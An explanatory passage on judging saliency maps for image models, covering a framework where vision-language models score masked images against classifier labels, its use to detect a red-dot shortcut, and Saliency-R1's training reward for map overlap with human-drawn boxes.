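Some recent systems automatically assess whether a map looks sensible. In *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) black out the parts of an image where the map is cold and show the rest to a language model with the classifier's label. The language model scores how well the visible parts fit the label, from 0 to 5. If the label is correct and the score is high, the system records that the classifier has a strong understanding of the image.

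On 200 images, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with the researchers' own scores at 0.54, and Gemini-1.5-flash's at 0.50. The researchers' scores correlated with one another at 0.71 on average. A measure based on deletion and insertion reached 0.35, but that doesn't make it a worse test of the classifier, because it measures whether the output depends on a region, not whether the region looks right to a person.

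The system can still be useful. Nguyen and colleagues trained 31 classifiers of cats and dogs, some of them on data in which every cat picture had a red dot in the corner. The share of images with a wrong label or a low score was a fairly good guide to which classifiers had trained with the dot (an absolute correlation of 0.70). But a shortcut outside the animal is the easiest kind for this method to catch. It would probably miss a classifier that relied on the guitar's shape and ignored the sound, because the visible region would contain a guitar, the label would be "guitar", and the score would probably be high. A more capable language model would have the same problem, because it would still receive only the masked picture and the label. Nguyen and colleagues recommend the system only as a supporting tool.

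*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses sensible-looking maps as a training target. Its model answers questions about images, and training rewards it when more of the heat in its attention-based map falls inside boxes that people drew around the relevant region. The hottest point fell inside the box for 38.6% of test questions, compared with 32.6% after similar training without this reward. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was also 1.5 points higher, so the reward may well have improved how the model uses images.

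Gong and colleagues describe the result as more faithful reasoning, but the training directly optimised the overlap, so the overlap is no longer independent evidence of that. They ran deletion and insertion tests on their maps, but with an untuned model. Repeating those tests on the trained model would show whether its answers had come to depend on the boxed regions or mainly the maps had changed.
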